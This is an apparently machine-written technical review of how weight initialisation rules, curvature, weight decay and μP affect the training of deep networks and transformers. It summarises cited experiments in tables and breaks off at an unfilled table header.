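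At the endpoint the signal shrinks, with q close to 1/(2ℓ), so deeper layers use a more nearly linear part of tanh. The compression rate then falls roughly as 1/(2ℓ²). Its sum over all layers is finite, so some of the original similarity survives. Gradients also shrink with depth, but as a power of the depth rather than exponentially.

Combette and colleagues also prove that in this limit the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the correlations between the network's outputs for different inputs. In the lazy regime, this kernel determines what gradient descent learns and how fast, so learning depends on the similarities between inputs that remain after the forward pass. The result holds for bounded, smooth activation functions such as tanh and sine, and for networks whose width goes to infinity before their depth does.

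Narrow networks behave differently. Caesar trained a hundred tanh networks of width 64 for each of several initialisation rules. Each network made two passes through MNIST, with a learning rate chosen separately for each rule and depth.

| Starting weights | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1/(3n), PyTorch's default | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Variance 1/n, Glorot rule | 94.4% | 71.3% |
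| Variance 2/n, He rule | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| On the edge of chaos, at a point chosen for the depth | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Variance 1/n, orthogonal matrices | 95.4% | 94.3% |

Without PyTorch's default, the best and worst results differ by less than 2 percentage points at 32 layers and by almost 38 at 96. The default failed at both depths. On average, it shrinks the squared distance between two inputs at least threefold per layer, leaving less than a millionth of a billionth of it after 32 layers. An accuracy of 11.35% is exactly the share of ones among the MNIST test images, so these networks evidently gave the same answer for every image. The output biases can still learn which digit is most common because their gradients are not multiplied by activations.

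Combette and colleagues recommend the Glorot rule for tanh, but at 96 layers it did worse than another point on the edge. Their theory assumes that networks are much wider than they are deep, but these are deeper than they are wide, so random fluctuations build up. Random orthogonal matrices, which scale the length of every vector by the same factor, remove most of the fluctuation. Combette and colleagues predict this benefit, and in Caesar's runs orthogonal matrices raised accuracy from 71.3% to 94.3% at the same variance. For the fourth row of the table, Caesar also rescaled the first layer, and attributes most of the gain over the standard rules to the two changes together. That row therefore does not isolate the effect of position on the edge.

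### Flat starts

A larger learning rate usually cannot make up for a small gradient because of curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measure the curvature in different directions.

Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021), in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods*, study a chain of L layers with one weight each. Let the chain learn to output 1 for an input of 1, and start all its weights at the same value w. Gradient descent with very small steps then raises each weight at the rate

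w^(L−1) (1 − w^L)

For w = 0.707, each layer halves the square of the signal, as the linear rule does on average in a ReLU network. The weights initially change at a rate of 0.043 in a 10-layer chain and 0.00004 in a 30-layer chain. Orvieto and colleagues' solution implies that they need at least 1.9 units of time to approach the correct value of 1 with 10 layers and at least 585 with 30, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

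Near the solution, however, the curvature of the chain is L, so gradient descent is unstable there if the learning rate exceeds 2/L. At this limit, the 10-layer chain needs about 9 steps and the 30-layer chain about 8,800. A learning rate large enough to cross the flat region quickly would be far too large for the steep region beyond it.

Wider networks have the same problem. Orvieto and colleagues prove that when the variance of the initial weights is too small, gradients and curvature shrink together as layers are added. Gradient descent then starts on a plateau that slopes very slightly up in some directions and down in others. The noise from sampling training examples does not help much, because leaving such a plateau takes longer as the curvature falls.

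Adaptive optimisers escape small gradients more easily. RMSprop divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so its steps hardly depend on how small the gradients are. In the chain, it moves the weights at a rate of about 1 or more from the start, taking them from 0.707 to 1 in about 0.3 units of time at any depth. Orvieto and colleagues found the same advantage in a ReLU network with 128 layers of 32 neurons, which was so narrow that gradients and curvature vanished under the He rule. RMSprop trained this network, while plain stochastic gradient descent struggled. RMSprop also trained a 500-layer image network with its normalisation and skip connections removed.

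The first-step account predicts this, because an optimiser that ignores the size of gradients should depend less on a rule that controls their size. Such an optimiser still should not be able to restore lost differences between inputs. In Schoenholz and colleagues' experiments, the limit of 6ξ did hold for RMSprop too, though those runs lasted only 300 steps.

### Curvature and the learning rate

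Weights that are too large cause the opposite problem. If the loss along some direction is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. This brings w closer to zero only if η is below 2/λ, so the direction of greatest curvature limits the learning rate for the whole network. *Taming Curvature* (2026) describes a similar limit for adaptive methods such as Adam, based on the curvature after the optimiser has rescaled each direction.

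Skorski and colleagues use this limit to derive the initialisation rules in a different way. To a good approximation, the curvature with respect to one layer's weights is the product of the squared size of the layer's input, the squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to the layer, and the curvature of the loss at the output. The first two quantities together contain a variance factor from each of the other L−1 layers, so if every layer's variance is wrong by a factor of β, the curvature is wrong by β^(L−1). Keeping both the forward and backward products of these factors near 1 gives the Glorot rule for smooth activation functions and the He rule for ReLU. Each layer then has moderate curvature, so the same learning rate works for all of them.

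Skorski and colleagues advise choosing the variance of the initial weights so that the largest curvature is close to 1, and they tested this on two small networks. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.1 gave curvatures between 0.5 and 2.8 and a loss of 0.32 to 0.33 on MNIST after two passes through the data. A standard deviation of 1 raised the curvature to as much as 24 and the loss to 8.65. At 0.005 the curvature was about 200 times too small, but the loss rose only to 0.42. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was more sensitive. Its loss fell to 1.92 at a curvature of 0.8, but at 0.35 it stayed at 2.30, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability.

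The target value of 1 has no special meaning, because stability depends on the product of curvature and learning rate. Training can also work at rates above the limit of 2/λ. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) cites work in which modern networks performed best at rates between 2/λ and 12/λ, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) cites workable rates of up to 40/λ when the curvature falls during training. A network that starts ten times too steep may therefore correct itself, but a 30-layer ReLU network with twice the right variance in every layer starts about 500 million times too steep, which is far outside this range.

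### Why doesn't training undo a good start?

The first-step account explains why the choice of rule matters more in deeper networks and why the assumptions can fail later without ruining the result. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) offers some direct evidence on the second point. It reports that networks trained on MNIST with the usual loss learned even though their dynamics were supercritical (past the critical point) under all four initialisation schemes it compared. However, adding a penalty that kept the dynamics critical raised their accuracy, so leaving the critical point seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat.

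The account doesn't explain what keeps training from ruining the scale again. Bukva and colleagues ask why the network stays close enough to its starting regime for the initialisation to matter, even though the weights develop dependencies during training.

The chain of single weights gives part of the answer. Near the solution, a scale error changes the output and so produces a strong gradient that corrects it. In a 30-layer chain, the gradient is 0.19 when every weight is 1% too small, about 4,500 times the gradient when every weight is 0.707, or 29% too small. Gradient descent can therefore maintain a good scale much more easily than it can find one. This fits the results in *Extended critical regimes of deep neural networks* (2022), where networks that started deep in the critical regime trained in fewer than 50 passes through the data, while those with deeply chaotic starts had not reached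 93% test accuracy after 650.

Training also changes what determines the curvature. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review evidence that when gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. From then on, it depends more on the learning rate than on the variance of the starting weights.

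Neither mechanism protects individual layers. The loss depends on the network's output, which can have the right size even if one layer enlarges the signal a thousandfold and another shrinks it by the same factor. The alignment that Everett and colleagues measured could cause large distortions. At an alignment exponent of 0.7, a layer with 4,096 inputs enlarges the signal's mean square 28 times, so 30 such layers would multiply it by 10⁴³ if nothing counteracted this.

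## When does the initial scale leave a lasting mark, and when is it forgotten?

A layer may keep roughly its starting scale because training never moves it far. The rules may therefore also work because part of what they set up survives and keeps helping, even though the calculation behind it no longer holds. Very wide networks can learn through tiny relative changes to their weights, and training in very small steps conserves the balance of size between neighbouring layers, but ordinary training rarely meets these conditions. In a large experiment where the initial scale did leave a lasting mark, the He rule's scale was far from the best.

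### Wide networks that barely move

Suppose a hidden layer of n neurons feeds a single output, and training needs to change that output by 1. Each neuron has n inputs of mean square 1, and all weights have variance 1/n. If every neuron's activation changes by about 1/√n in the helpful direction, each neuron contributes about 1/n to the change in output, and the n contributions add up to 1. A relative update of 1/√n to the hidden weights would move a pre-activation by a full standard deviation, so moving it by only 1/√n of a standard deviation takes a relative update of 1/n. With 1,000 neurons, the pre-activations move by 3% of their standard deviation and the hidden weights by 0.1% of their size.

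This is the lazy regime. The variance formula stays accurate because the size of the weights and their alignment with the inputs change little. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that, in the limit of infinite width, the pre-activations keep their initial normal distribution.

Width is only one route to this regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when a network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. For a squared-error loss, they show that this happens if the following quantity is much smaller than 1:

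κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

Here h(w₀) is the list of outputs at the starting weights and y* is the list of targets. Dh is the rate at which the outputs change with the weights, and D²h is the rate at which Dh changes with them. A small κ means the network can reach its targets before the weights move far enough to alter Dh. If the outputs start at zero, multiplying the network's output function by α divides κ by α. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by 2^q, so large initial weights also make training lazier.

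Weights with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/n, as in the Glorot and He rules, lead to the lazy regime if all the layers become wide enough. But Chizat and colleagues argue that networks which perform well are far from this limit. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the outputs multiplied by increasingly large factors. Accuracy fell, then levelled off as the networks became fully lazy. A widened VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, reached 89.7% accuracy in normal training and 61.7% in lazy training. A widened residual network reached 91.0% and 56.7%. A linear classifier on fixed random features reached 84.2%, higher than either lazy network.

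Part of this gap comes from slow optimisation, because the lazy networks fitted only 61% and 55% of their training images. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. But the alignment exponent that Everett and colleagues measured in transformers is more direct evidence that practical networks are not lazy. It rose well above 0.5, and would have stayed near 0.5 if pre-activations had hardly changed.

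Great width does not force a network to be lazy either. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that other infinite-width limits exist and can perform better. Bordelon and Pehlevan obtain one by dividing the output by an extra factor proportional to √n and raising the learning rate to match. Each neuron's activation must then change by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the features change at any width.

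### Directions that training leaves alone

A network can learn new features and still keep most of its starting weights. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for linear networks that start from orthogonal matrices all scaled by the same factor ε. The proof assumes hidden layers of equal width and inputs with uncorrelated components of equal size. If the network has r outputs and layers of width d, gradient descent changes each hidden weight matrix in at most 2r directions. In the remaining directions, at least d − 2r of them, the matrix keeps its initial singular vectors and singular value ε. With ten outputs and layers of width 1,000, at least 980 of the 1,000 directions stay unchanged.

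Although the theorem does not cover ReLU networks, its result resembles what Nishikawa and colleagues found in AlexNet, whose large fully connected layers had about ten outlying singular values after training. The theorem also shows that the directions that keep their initial values play no part in fitting the targets, so we can learn little about the initialisation rules from their persistence. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, removes even these initial values. After t steps with learning rate η and decay strength λ, the singular value in these directions is ε(1 − ηλ)^t, which tends to zero.

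### Why balanced layers stay balanced

Although the loss does not protect individual layers, gradient descent with very small steps keeps one from growing while its neighbour shrinks to compensate. The proof, by Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, follows a single hidden neuron with incoming weights w, outgoing weights v, pre-activation s and activation f(s). Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the squared lengths of the two sets of weights change at the rates

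d‖w‖²/dt = −2g f′(s) s

d‖v‖²/dt = −2g f(s)

For ReLU, leaky ReLU and linear neurons, f′(s)s equals f(s), so the two rates are the same and the difference ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² never changes. Summing this difference over all the neurons in a layer shows that gradient flow also conserves the difference in squared norm between adjacent weight matrices.

Du and colleagues state that under the Glorot and He rules, the squared lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights differ only slightly at the start. This is true for layers of equal width, where the He rule gives both an average squared length of 2, but not for the last hidden layer of a classifier. If that layer has 1,000 neurons and feeds ten outputs, the squared length of each neuron's outgoing weights is only 0.02 on average.

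Gradient flow conserves the difference between layers' squared norms, not their ratio, so an early imbalance can become unimportant as the weights grow. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network whose weight matrices started with squared norms of about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the squared norms were 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The first was still about 10 larger than the second, but the ratio between them had fallen from 10 to 1.2.

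*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the law fails, and the difference drifts, if scaling a neuron's input does not scale its output by the same factor. The law therefore does not cover tanh, the function for which Glorot and Bengio designed their rule. However, *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends such laws to residual networks and transformers, and shows that adding a skip connection to a block leaves its laws unchanged.

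### Two weights, one product

The smallest example has two weights in a row and the loss

½(ab − 1)²

Any pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). At such a solution, the largest curvature of the loss is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The largest stable learning rate is 2 divided by this curvature, so it is 1 for the first pair and about 0.02, or fifty times smaller, for the second.

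Gradient flow on this loss conserves the imbalance D = a² − b², as *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) notes. The starting weights therefore determine which solution it reaches, and the curvature there is √(D² + 4). A start at (10, 0) has D = 100 and ends with a curvature of about 100. Starts at (0.1, 0.1) and (3, 3) both have D = 0 and both end at (1, 1), although the second is thirty times as large. In this example, gradient flow removes an error in the common scale of the weights but preserves an error in their balance.

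A variance rule that gives neighbouring layers similar norms could therefore help for a whole training run by keeping the network where large learning rates are stable. But real training uses finite steps, and these erode the imbalance. One step of gradient descent changes it to

D_new = D [1 − η²(ab − 1)²]

The terms proportional to η cancel, so the law holds in the limit of small steps. The remaining term reduces the imbalance unless η|ab − 1| is too large. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) describes this as a systematic movement towards flatter solutions. The reduction stops when the error reaches zero, so a network that learns quickly keeps most of its imbalance. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) makes this point for longer chains of weights. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that in shallow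 linear networks the final imbalance is smaller than under gradient flow but almost never zero.

How much of the initial imbalance survives depends strongly on the learning rate. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) started the two weights at (1, 6), where D is −35, and used the loss (ab − 1)², without the factor of ½. D stayed near −35 at a learning rate of 0.01 but went to about −3 at 0.04. The formula explains the difference. The larger rate is too high for the steep solution nearby, so the weights overshoot, the error grows, and the imbalance falls by about nine tenths in the first three steps.

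### Measuring initialisation memory

Das and colleagues then tested how much the initial scale still affects real networks after training. They trained ResNet-9, a small residual network with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10. The starting weights had variance σ²/n_in, with 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5. The He rule corresponds to σ = 1.41. They trained every combination of these scales with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks. Each run lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data), and the learning rate started at 0.001 and gradually decayed. They measured initialisation memory, which is the gap in mean test accuracy between the best and the worst initial scale.

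With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at σ = 0.1 to 58.6% at σ = 2.5, a gap of 26.5 percentage points, although the networks fitted more than 99.5% of their training images at every scale. The final size of the weights also depended on their initial size. The gap was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and 4.0 with Muon.

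Das and colleagues extended SGD training to 5,000 epochs at five of the scales, and the gap barely changed. This control used a single seed, but gaps of more than 20 points are much larger than the usual differences between seeds in these experiments.

With SGD, however, the effect of the initial scale can disappear if the training recipe changes. Das and colleagues also tried a standard, well-tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay, and random flips and crops of the images. At a batch size of 128, networks that started at σ = 0.1 and at σ = 2.5 both reached 94.2%, the best result in the study. The study compared only these two extremes under this recipe, so a scale in between could give a different result, though this is unlikely.

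Greater depth changes how a bad initial scale does harm. Under low-rate SGD with a batch size of 128, ResNet-56 had a gap of 24.2 points, about the same as the smaller network's. But at σ = 2.5 its training accuracy reached only about 61%, so in this network the large initial scale prevented it from fitting the training data well.

### Why a large start keeps costing accuracy

The two-weight example cannot fully explain these results, because Das and colleagues changed the common scale of the layers, which has no lasting effect in that example. Batch normalisation offers a more direct explanation. It cancels any rescaling of the weights, so the loss has no slope in the direction of the weight vector. Gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, therefore keeps a normalised layer's weight vector at its initial length.

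The relative update depends on this size. If σ doubles, the gradient halves and the weights double, so the relative update falls to a quarter. In general, the relative update is proportional to η/σ². From σ = 0.1 to σ = 2.5, it falls 625-fold at the same learning rate, so the sweep over initial scales also varied the relative step size.

We can check this against Das and colleagues' runs at other learning rates. The table orders some of their SGD results by η/σ², all with a batch size of 128 and no weight decay.

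| Learning rate η | Initial scale σ | η/σ² | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.00016 | 58.6% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 67.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.0016 | 64.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.016 | 77.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 82.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 84.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 84.1% |

Each result at a learning rate of 0.01 comes from a single seed, but accuracy follows the ratio closely until the ratio becomes too large. The two runs with a ratio of 0.1 had final accuracies within 0.2 points of each other, although their initial scales differed tenfold. At a batch size of 16, the pattern is similar for the two lower learning rates but does not hold at a learning rate of 0.1, where the networks no longer fitted their training data well.

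The 5,000-epoch runs suggest that the size of each step matters more than the total distance the weights can move. At a batch size of 16, the network that started at σ = 2.5 reached 66.1% after 5,000 epochs. The network that started at σ = 1 reached 74.3% after only 300, even though its accumulated learning rate, divided by σ², was about a fifth as large. The output layer may also contribute, since it normally has no batch normalisation after it, and large output weights make training lazier.

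### How fast training forgets

Das and colleagues explain the differences between recipes with three time scales, each a sum over all training steps:

- for the noise of small batches, the sum of η² divided by the batch size b
- for weight decay of strength λ, λ times the sum of η
- for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the sum of η

These results come from linear networks. Each finite step changes the imbalance between layers only in proportion to η², where η is the learning rate, and the part of this change due to noise shrinks as the batch grows. The noise continues even after the network fits the data on average, because gradients still differ between batches. Weight decay with coefficient λ shrinks the imbalance by a fraction proportional to λη per step. Adam rescales the gradients of different weights by different amounts, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel.

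The next table applies the first two sums to SGD runs of 300 epochs. Like Das and colleagues' estimates, it leaves out learning rate decay.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Weight decay λ | Noise sum | Decay sum | Gap between initial scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0 | 26.5 points |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 23.8 points |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0 | 4.7 | 0 | 9.7 points |
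| 128 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.3 | 0 | 8.1 points |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 17.4 points |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 4.7 | 0.9 points |

The gap shrinks once either sum exceeds about 1. Training for 5,000 epochs at the lowest learning rate raises the noise sum to only 0.012, which is why training longer did not help on its own. In the well-tuned recipe, the decay sum is about 3, or about 30 if we include momentum, which multiplies the total effect of each gradient by ten.

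Das and colleagues present the sums as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about networks with batch normalisation. The sum for adaptive optimisers is the least secure, because it measures how fast Adam can change the imbalance but not whether Adam reduces it. In the two-weight example, when Adam used the full dataset for each step, D moved only from −35 to about −27 before the gradients vanished. D reached zero only with noisy batches.

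### Can persistence explain the rules' success?

In these experiments, the persistence of the starting scale does not explain why the rules work. The scale persisted most under low-rate SGD, where accuracy was 85.0% at σ = 0.1 but only 67.5% at σ = 1 and 62.0% at σ = 1.8. The last two values lie on either side of the He rule's 1.41, so the He scale was a poor choice there. Under the well-tuned recipe, the starting scale did not persist, and even a 25-fold difference in it had no effect on accuracy.

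This evidence comes from one dataset and one family of networks. Batch normalisation controls the size of the signals regardless of the starting variance, so the experiments cannot show whether a persistent scale would help a network without normalisation. A network without normalisation does gain from starting in balance if it is trained by SGD with small steps and no weight decay. But most large networks are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, usually with weight decay, and both Adam-like optimisers and weight decay break the conservation law.

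Some traces of the starting weights survive ordinary training. Sakai and Ichikawa, for example, found that most weights in a transformer kept their initial signs. But these traces need not affect performance, and the initial signs do not depend on the initial scale. Das and colleagues conclude that, with enough regularisation, initialisation still matters for making training stable and deep networks trainable, but should not be expected to have a lasting effect on the final network.

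## What keeps signals stable after the assumptions have failed?

In most modern training runs, the starting variance loses its influence well before the end. Signals and gradients still stay within a usable range because normalisation layers reset the size of the signals on every forward pass, skip connections carry signals and gradients past the weights, and weight decay brings the weights to a size that depends on the learning rate and the decay strength. On this account, the initialisation rules only have to be right until these controls take effect. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured this transition in language models in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*.

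### Normalisation and skip connections

Transformers use layer normalisation or its simpler variant, RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides each token's activation vector by its root mean square, which gives the vector the same size however much earlier layers have enlarged it. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, called the gain.

In a common residual design, each block normalises a copy of the running signal, processes the copy and adds the result back. Errors of scale then add up instead of multiplying. Thirty plain layers that each enlarge the signal's mean square 28 times, as in the earlier example, would multiply it by 10⁴³. If thirty residual blocks enlarge the mean square of their normalised input by the same factor, each adds a signal with a mean square of 28. The total is about 840 if these contributions are unrelated and about 25,500 if they all point the same way. Normalisation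 then removes this growth from the copy that the next block processes.

In the backward pass, the skip connection carries the gradient back unchanged, while the path through a block divides it by the root mean square of the running signal. As that signal grows from block to block, later blocks change the gradient less.

Depth is therefore less of a problem than in plain networks. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in transformers with 3 to 192 layers, the best learning rate shifted less with depth than with width, even without a correction for depth. Multiplying each block's output by 1/L, where L is the number of layers, and adjusting the learning rate to match still lowered the loss. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) finds that with layer normalisation,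 the best learning rate under standard scaling stayed the same at every depth tested, but changed when width and depth grew together.

Normalisation doesn't control how fast the weights change, and large weights still receive small relative updates, as in Das and colleagues' experiments.

### The size at which weight decay balances growth

AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. It also adds an update whose entries have a root mean square of about η, because Adam divides gradients by their recent size. If normalisation cancels the size of the weights, the gradient is perpendicular to them, and random gradients are perpendicular to them on average anyway. By Pythagoras' theorem, the mean square ρ² of the weights then changes at each step to

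ρ²_new = (1 − ηλ)² ρ² + η²

Growth and shrinkage balance when 2ηλρ² is about equal to η². The weights therefore settle at

ρ² = η / 2λ

and the relative update, η/ρ, settles at √(2ηλ). The starting variance appears in neither formula.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived such balances for several optimisers, including stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Their derivation treats the gradients as pure noise, but they report that its predictions hold well in real networks. Momentum doesn't change AdamW's equilibrium size, but at the usual setting of 0.9 it shrinks each update to 0.23 times its size without momentum. For SGD, the equilibrium size also depends on the gradients, but the relative update again depends on the product ηλ.

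The equilibrium weight size can be far from the starting size. In the widest language model that Kosson, Welborn and colleagues trained, the weights in layers with 2,048 inputs start with a root mean square of 0.022. With η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, the formula gives an equilibrium of 0.141, more than six times as large. With η = 0.00025 and λ = 1.6, it gives 0.009, less than half the starting size. The product ηλ is the same in both cases, and so is the relative update.

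To test how much the size of the weights matters, Kosson and colleagues varied the learning rate η and weight decay λ at this width while keeping their product fixed. The final loss changed only slightly, except that very high learning rates made training unstable. In a block they examined, the learned gain cancelled differences in the size of the query weights, so the queries had the same magnitude in every run. But each branch has only one gain, and the size of the attention branch's output did vary with the weight decay.

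In such a run, the learning rate η rises for 2,000 steps and then falls linearly to zero over 18,000. If the product of η and the weight decay coefficient λ peaks at 0.0004, decay shrinks the contribution of the initial weights to about 2% of its original size.

Without weight decay, the weights of a normalised layer keep growing. If ρ₀² is their initial mean square, the relative update after t steps at a constant learning rate is

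1 / √(ρ₀²/η² + t)

For the model above with η = 0.004, ρ₀²/η² is about 30. After a few hundred steps, t is much larger than this, so the relative update hardly depends on the starting variance or the learning rate. The relative update also keeps shrinking, which can slow learning too much.

### The independence assumption inside μP

Kosson and colleagues restate μP's aim, equal feature change at every width, in terms of relative updates. Let a layer with weights W turn a batch of inputs X into outputs Y = WX, and let an update ΔW change the outputs by ΔY = ΔW X. Define the alignment of the weights and of the update as

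α_W = ‖WX‖ / (‖W‖ ‖X‖)

α_ΔW = ‖ΔW X‖ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖X‖)

Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging gives

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (α_ΔW / α_W) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

If a layer's inputs are held fixed, the relative change in its features equals the relative update to its weights multiplied by the alignment ratio, α_ΔW/α_W.

The value of α_W comes from the same calculation as variance-preserving initialisation. For random weights of variance σ², w·x has mean square σ²‖x‖². A neuron with n inputs has a weight vector whose squared length averages nσ², so α_W is 1/√n. An update computed from one example points along that example's input, so α_ΔW is 1. The alignment ratio is therefore √n, which is about 11 for 128 inputs and 45 for 2,048.

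To keep the relative feature change constant, μP makes the relative update proportional to 1/√n. Under Adam, each entry of the update has size η and each initial weight has size 1/√n, so the relative update is η√n and the learning rate must be proportional to 1/n. μP accounts for how updates depend on the inputs, which the initialisation rules leave out, but it still assumes that the weights themselves are independent of the inputs.

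### The alignment ratio falls to about 1

Kosson and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-type models with 20 blocks and widths from 128 to 2,048, the widest with a billion parameters. They trained each model for 20,000 steps on batches of about a million tokens. The alignment ratio started at a value that depended on width, but soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide models. Halfway through training it was close to 1 in every layer, although μP assumes about 45 for most layers of the widest model. At a ratio of 1, changing a layer's weights by 1% changes its output by about 1%, whatever the layer's width.

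This seems to conflict with Haas and colleagues' finding that the alignment of updates hardly depends on width. But they measured the total change in the weights since initialisation, whereas Kosson and colleagues measured single steps.

One cause of the fall is batch size. When an update averages the gradients of B examples, each example's pre-activation changes for two reasons. Its own gradient contributes a term proportional to ‖x‖², or n. The other B − 1 gradients contribute terms of typical size √n with random signs, which add up to about √(Bn). The other examples' combined contribution is therefore larger once B exceeds n, and the update is then no better aligned with the inputs than a random matrix. In a language model every token counts as an example, so B was 1,048,576 in these runs, while no layer had more than 6,144 inputs.

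Early in training the gradients of different examples agree, which keeps the alignment high even in large batches. Kosson and colleagues describe this agreement by φ, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared deviation of single gradients from it. In a simple model with random inputs,

α_ΔW ≈ √(1/n + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ))

The table applies this formula with B = 1,048,576 and α_W fixed at 1/√n.

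| Agreement between gradients, φ | Alignment ratio, 128 inputs | Alignment ratio, 2,048 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

When the gradients agree closely, the ratio is about four times as large in the wider layer, as μP assumes. The difference disappears as training proceeds and the gradients agree less.

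The other cause is that the weights gradually become a sum of past updates. Once decay and accumulated updates have made the initial matrix insignificant, the weights' alignment with the inputs depends mainly on that of recent updates. If recent updates are about as well aligned as the current one, the ratio is close to 1. Kosson and colleagues offer this as intuition, since they find the alignment of the weights hard to analyse late in training. In their language models the update alignment changed most, while in image networks the alignment of the weights also changed considerably. The ratio dropped to about 1 even without weight decay, so decay isn't responsible for the fall.

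### Why the form of weight decay matters

If the ratio is about 1 at every width, equal feature change requires equal relative updates, and μP's reduction of those updates for wide layers becomes a mistake. Whether the reduction persists depends on how the decay strength λ scales. When the width grows m-fold, μP divides AdamW's learning rate η by m. Standard weight decay leaves λ unchanged, so the equilibrium relative update √(2ηλ) falls by a factor of √m, as μP prescribes. Independent weight decay multiplies λ by m, so ηλ and the equilibrium relative update stay constant, which cancels μP's reduction.

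In Kosson and colleagues' measurements, only the independent form kept the relative feature change the same across widths late in training. It also kept the best learning rate nearly constant. The table gives the best learning rate before μP divides it by m.

| Width | Independent decay | Standard decay | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
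| 512 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

With standard decay, the learning rate would have to rise 16-fold from the narrowest to the widest model to keep the equilibrium update constant. The best rate rose eightfold, one step short on a grid of doublings. The advantage of independent decay is that a learning rate tuned on a small model can be reused on larger ones. When the rate was tuned at width 2,048, independent and standard decay gave nearly equal losses of 2.801 and 2.798, compared with 2.815 without decay.

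A further experiment removed the complications of weight decay by resetting the weights to their initial norm after every step, so the learning rate directly determined the relative update. The best relative update shrank with width in runs of 100 steps, much as μP predicts, but hardly changed with width in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps. The independence calculation therefore gives the right scaling at the start of training but not for longer runs.

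### μP as a warmup

Warmup is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. μP with independent decay has a similar effect. Compared with leaving η and λ unscaled, it makes the first relative update m times smaller but leaves the equilibrium update the same. If the weights start at the unscaled run's equilibrium size and the learning rate is constant, the ratio between the two runs' relative updates after t steps is

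1 / √(1 + (m² − 1)(1 − ηλ)^(2t))

which rises from 1/m towards 1. In a measured comparison at width 2,048, the ratio rose from 1/16 towards 1 faster than this model predicts.

In a normalised layer, larger initial weights keep updates small relative to the weights until the weight norm reaches equilibrium. The variance rule therefore affects the speed of early learning more than the size of the signals.

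If warmup is μP's main benefit in long runs, an explicit warmup schedule should be able to replace μP's scaling. To test this, Kosson and colleagues removed the scaling, kept the usual linear warmup over 10% of training, and also multiplied the learning rate by one of two factors. The first followed the formula above, adjusted for the changing learning rate, and the second rose exponentially from 1/m to 1 over half of training.

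| Method | Best learning rate, width 128 | Best learning rate, width 2,048 | Loss, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
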